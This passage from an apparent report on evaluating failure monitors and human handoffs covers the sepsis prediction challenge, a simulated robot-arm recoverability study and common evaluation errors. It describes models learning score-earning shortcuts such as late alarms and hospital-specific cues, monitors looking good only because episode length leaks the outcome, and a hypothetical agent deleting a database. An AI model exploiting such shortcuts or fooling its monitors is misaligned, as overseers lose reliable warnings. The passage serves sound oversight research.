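A medical competition came closer to testing for a deadline. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, in which 104 teams submitted algorithms for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour, the algorithm had to predict whether an intensive-care patient would develop sepsis, and each prediction earned or lost points:

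| | Algorithm predicts sepsis | Algorithm predicts no sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patient develops sepsis | Reward from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after, highest at 6 hours before; small penalty if earlier | Growing penalty from 6 hours before onset |
| Patient doesn't | Small penalty | No points |

The final score is

(total points − points for never predicting sepsis) / (best possible points − points for never predicting sepsis).

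A perfect algorithm scores 1, and one that never predicts sepsis scores 0. Unlike the two robotics scores, this one penalises alarms that come too early to be useful.

An algorithm can still earn points without giving a useful warning. A prediction two hours after onset is rewarded, and because every hour is scored, an algorithm can make up for a late first alarm by repeating it. *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees with Optimal Sample Weighting* (Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, 2019) proved that maximising a score of this kind is equivalent to minimising a weighted count of wrong predictions. Teams can therefore train models directly for the score, and those models will learn to make whatever predictions earn points, including late ones.

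Doctors' behaviour is another possible shortcut. The challenge dated the onset of sepsis partly by when doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. If a doctor who suspects an infection also orders other tests, an algorithm can "predict" sepsis by detecting those tests, but the doctor learns nothing new. Reyna and colleagues report that algorithms did worse at a hospital system whose data the teams had never received, particularly those that relied on one hospital's data-collection habits. One team's score fell from 0.522 on the two public datasets to 0.364 on data from a third hospital, according to *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis*.

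The competition also shows that an ordinary score like AUROC can be a poor predictor of the time-sensitive challenge score. Across algorithms, the rank correlations between the two scores were 0.79 and 0.84 at the two hospital systems that supplied training data, but only 0.05 at the third.

Reyna and colleagues say that hospitals can change the times and rewards to suit their needs, so the method is the easiest of the three to adapt to handoffs. For the database migrations, a designer could reward only the first alarm in each run, and only if it comes by minute 28. The score would then be on-time recall minus a penalty for false alarms.

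### Whether acting on the alarm helps

An on-time alarm is useful only if the help it brings works often enough to outweigh the harm from false alarms. In *RESCUE*, researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO measured this for simulated robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They ran 1,562 ordinary episodes, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted the simulation 128,340 times from 10,083 of these states.

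After some restarts the robot carried on, and after others it followed a scripted recovery in which it froze, sometimes lowered its gripper and let go, pulled back, and then returned control to the model. A state counted as recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the chance of success in the remaining time was at least 50%.

| Controller and tasks | Failures | Recoverable at some point by continuing | Recoverable at some point with the script |
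|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate random errors added | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, larger random errors added | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable at some point, either by letting the robot continue or by using the script. The last recoverable state typically came at step 44 of 220 if the robot continued and at step 64 with the script. The same script reduced the number of recoverable failures when the robot's main problem was random movement errors.

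Recoverability didn't always decline steadily either. In 8 of the 20 failures that the researchers measured more thoroughly, the scripted recovery stopped working and later worked again. A quick search for the deadline, like the one Shangguan and colleagues used for falling objects, could miss the later chance to recover.

When the robot could only continue, every real monitor raised its alarm late, after the last recoverable state, in more than half of the failures where the two could be compared. But with OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random time would also have been late in about 73% of recoverable failures, because the chance to recover often ended early. A test should therefore compare a monitor's timing with that of random alarms in the same runs.

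### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

The CSIRO researchers also calculated when it pays to stop the robot at an alarm, reset the scene and start again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and chose the cost of a step so that a typical successful episode costs 0.1. Stopping is better than never intervening only if the false-alarm rate is below

*f*\* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* · *c* · (*T* − *t*) / (Δ + *C*).

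Here *p* is the share of episodes that fail, and *d* is the share of failed episodes that the monitor flags. *c* is the cost of one step, *T* is the length of a failed episode, and *t* is the average time of the alarm. *C* is the average cost of completing a task without intervention. Δ is the cost of a reset minus the cost of the steps that a false alarm cuts off. The numerator of the second fraction is the saving from stopping failures early, and the denominator is the cost of interrupting a good episode and starting over.

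For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, a failed episode cost about 0.23 even if nobody stopped it, so no alarm could save more than that. A false alarm cost about 1.24, and there were 6.3 successes for every failure. An ideal monitor that flagged every failure at the first step could therefore afford a false-alarm rate of only about

0.23 / (1.24 × 6.3) ≈ 2.9%.

Across both controllers, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for an ideal monitor ranged from 2.0 to 3.3%, depending on when the false alarms came and how long the interrupted episodes would have lasted.

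Real monitors had even less room for false alarms. One that raised the alarm when the arm stopped making progress caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but only at step 133 on average, so it could help only if its false-alarm rate was below 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, and using it added 0.08 resets to the cost of each completed task. Responding to alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the monitors' extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the altered tasks, none was demonstrably better than never intervening. A monitor based on internal activations saved money in three of six tests with the weakened robot, which failed more often.

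Ordinary scores did not show this. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no combination had a lower cost than never intervening. The comparisons overlap, so these counts are descriptive and are not 75 separate pieces of evidence.

The limit of 2.0 to 3.3% applies to this cost model and shouldn't be used as a general rule for handoffs. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so the only loss was time. An agent that deletes a database does far more harm than wasting the minutes the deletion took. If a failure counts for 100 points and an interruption for 5, as before, Monitor B would be worth using even if it raised a false alarm in all 160 good runs, at least until supervisors began to ignore it.

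No person took part in the experiment. One chart labels the scripted recovery "escalate", but the script starts immediately and always does the same thing. A person would start later, so the request would have to come earlier, but a person might also rescue some of the 32 failures that neither option could.

### Errors that make a monitor look better than it is

Some common errors in testing leave signs that a reader can check for:

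| Error | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting lead in steps or as a share of the run | The results contain no clock times | Log the time of every step |
| Counting alarms after the damage as hits | Recall stays the same if every alarm moves five minutes later | Compare each alarm with the last useful moment |
| Simulating people who answer instantly | Requests and answers have the same timestamp | Draw delays from measured response times |
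| Testing on too many failures | Most alarms are genuine in the test but few are in use | Recalculate with the real failure rate |
| Letting run length reveal the outcome | A clock that ignores the run's content scores well | Let successful runs continue to the time limit |
| Reporting the false-alarm rate the designer aimed for | The rate is higher on new runs | Measure it on runs not used to set the threshold |

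PrefixGuard's leads and the curves from the clarification-timing study lack clock times, and HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 relies on a simulated person who answers instantly.

Too many failures in a test set mainly inflate precision. In the 200-run example, 20% of runs fail and 64% of Monitor B's alarms are genuine. If only 1% of migrations fail in practice, only about 7% of its alarms would be genuine.

On-time recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the share of failures in this way, so they are worth reporting. They can still mislead if the team produced extra failures artificially. Seligmann and colleagues created many of their failures by moving objects beyond the positions in the training data. A monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes may do better on such failures than on ordinary ones.

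An episode's length can reveal whether it failed, and this is the easiest clue to overlook. In the CSIRO experiment, successful episodes ended when the robot finished, while every failure lasted 220 steps. A score based only on elapsed time therefore separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers compared only the early part of each episode, the AUROC of the progress-checking monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637. An alarm at a fixed step also passed Seligmann and colleagues' detection-time test on three of four test sets. In their own experiments, Seligmann and colleagues avoided this problem by letting every episode continue to the time limit, even after the robot had succeeded.

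The false-alarm rate often rises when the threshold is tested on new episodes. The CSIRO researchers aimed for 5%, but their monitor based on internal activations averaged 26.5%. Reporting only the target would have understated the false alarms by a factor of about five.

### A trial with real supervisors

Replaying old runs shows when an alarm would have come, but not how a person would have responded. Seligmann and colleagues leave for future work a system in which an operator takes over after an alarm. To find out whether a monitor helps, an organisation has to run a trial in which the people who will use the monitor do their normal work in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm.

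The trial should compare the monitor's alarms with no alarms, random alarms at the same rate, and a routine check at a fixed time. If checking every migration at minute 25 rescues as many databases for the same effort, the organisation doesn't need the monitor. Assigning each supervisor to one condition for several weeks is better than mixing conditions, because false alarms from one monitor may change how people respond to another.

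Such a trial needs many runs. If supervisors rescue 30% of failing runs in one condition and 60% in the other, the trial needs about 42 failing runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of migrations fail, that means about 840 migrations per condition, and more if a few supervisors handle most of them. The organisation could plant faults to get results sooner, but if faults become much more common than usual, supervisors will take alarms more seriously than they would in practice.

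The main result should be the share of failing runs that end well. The total should include runs in which no alarm came or nobody answered. The timestamps for each request help explain this result. If supervisors open requests quickly but act slowly, the message probably needs more work, but if requests wait in a queue, an earlier alarm may help more. The organisation should also record how much time the alarms take from other work, and whether responses slow over the weeks as people get used to false alarms.

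A takeover can be fast and still go wrong, for example if a supervisor pauses the agent in time but misreads the fault and approves the deletion anyway. Reviewers who don't know which condition a run belonged to should therefore judge the finished work. They should check whether the supervisor found the real cause, whether the repair introduced new errors, and how many sound runs were damaged because someone responded to a false alarm. Some of these problems will be visible only later. In the database example, reviewers who check the customer records a week after the migration could find orders that a hurried supervisor restored with the wrong date, even though the log recorded the takeover as a success.
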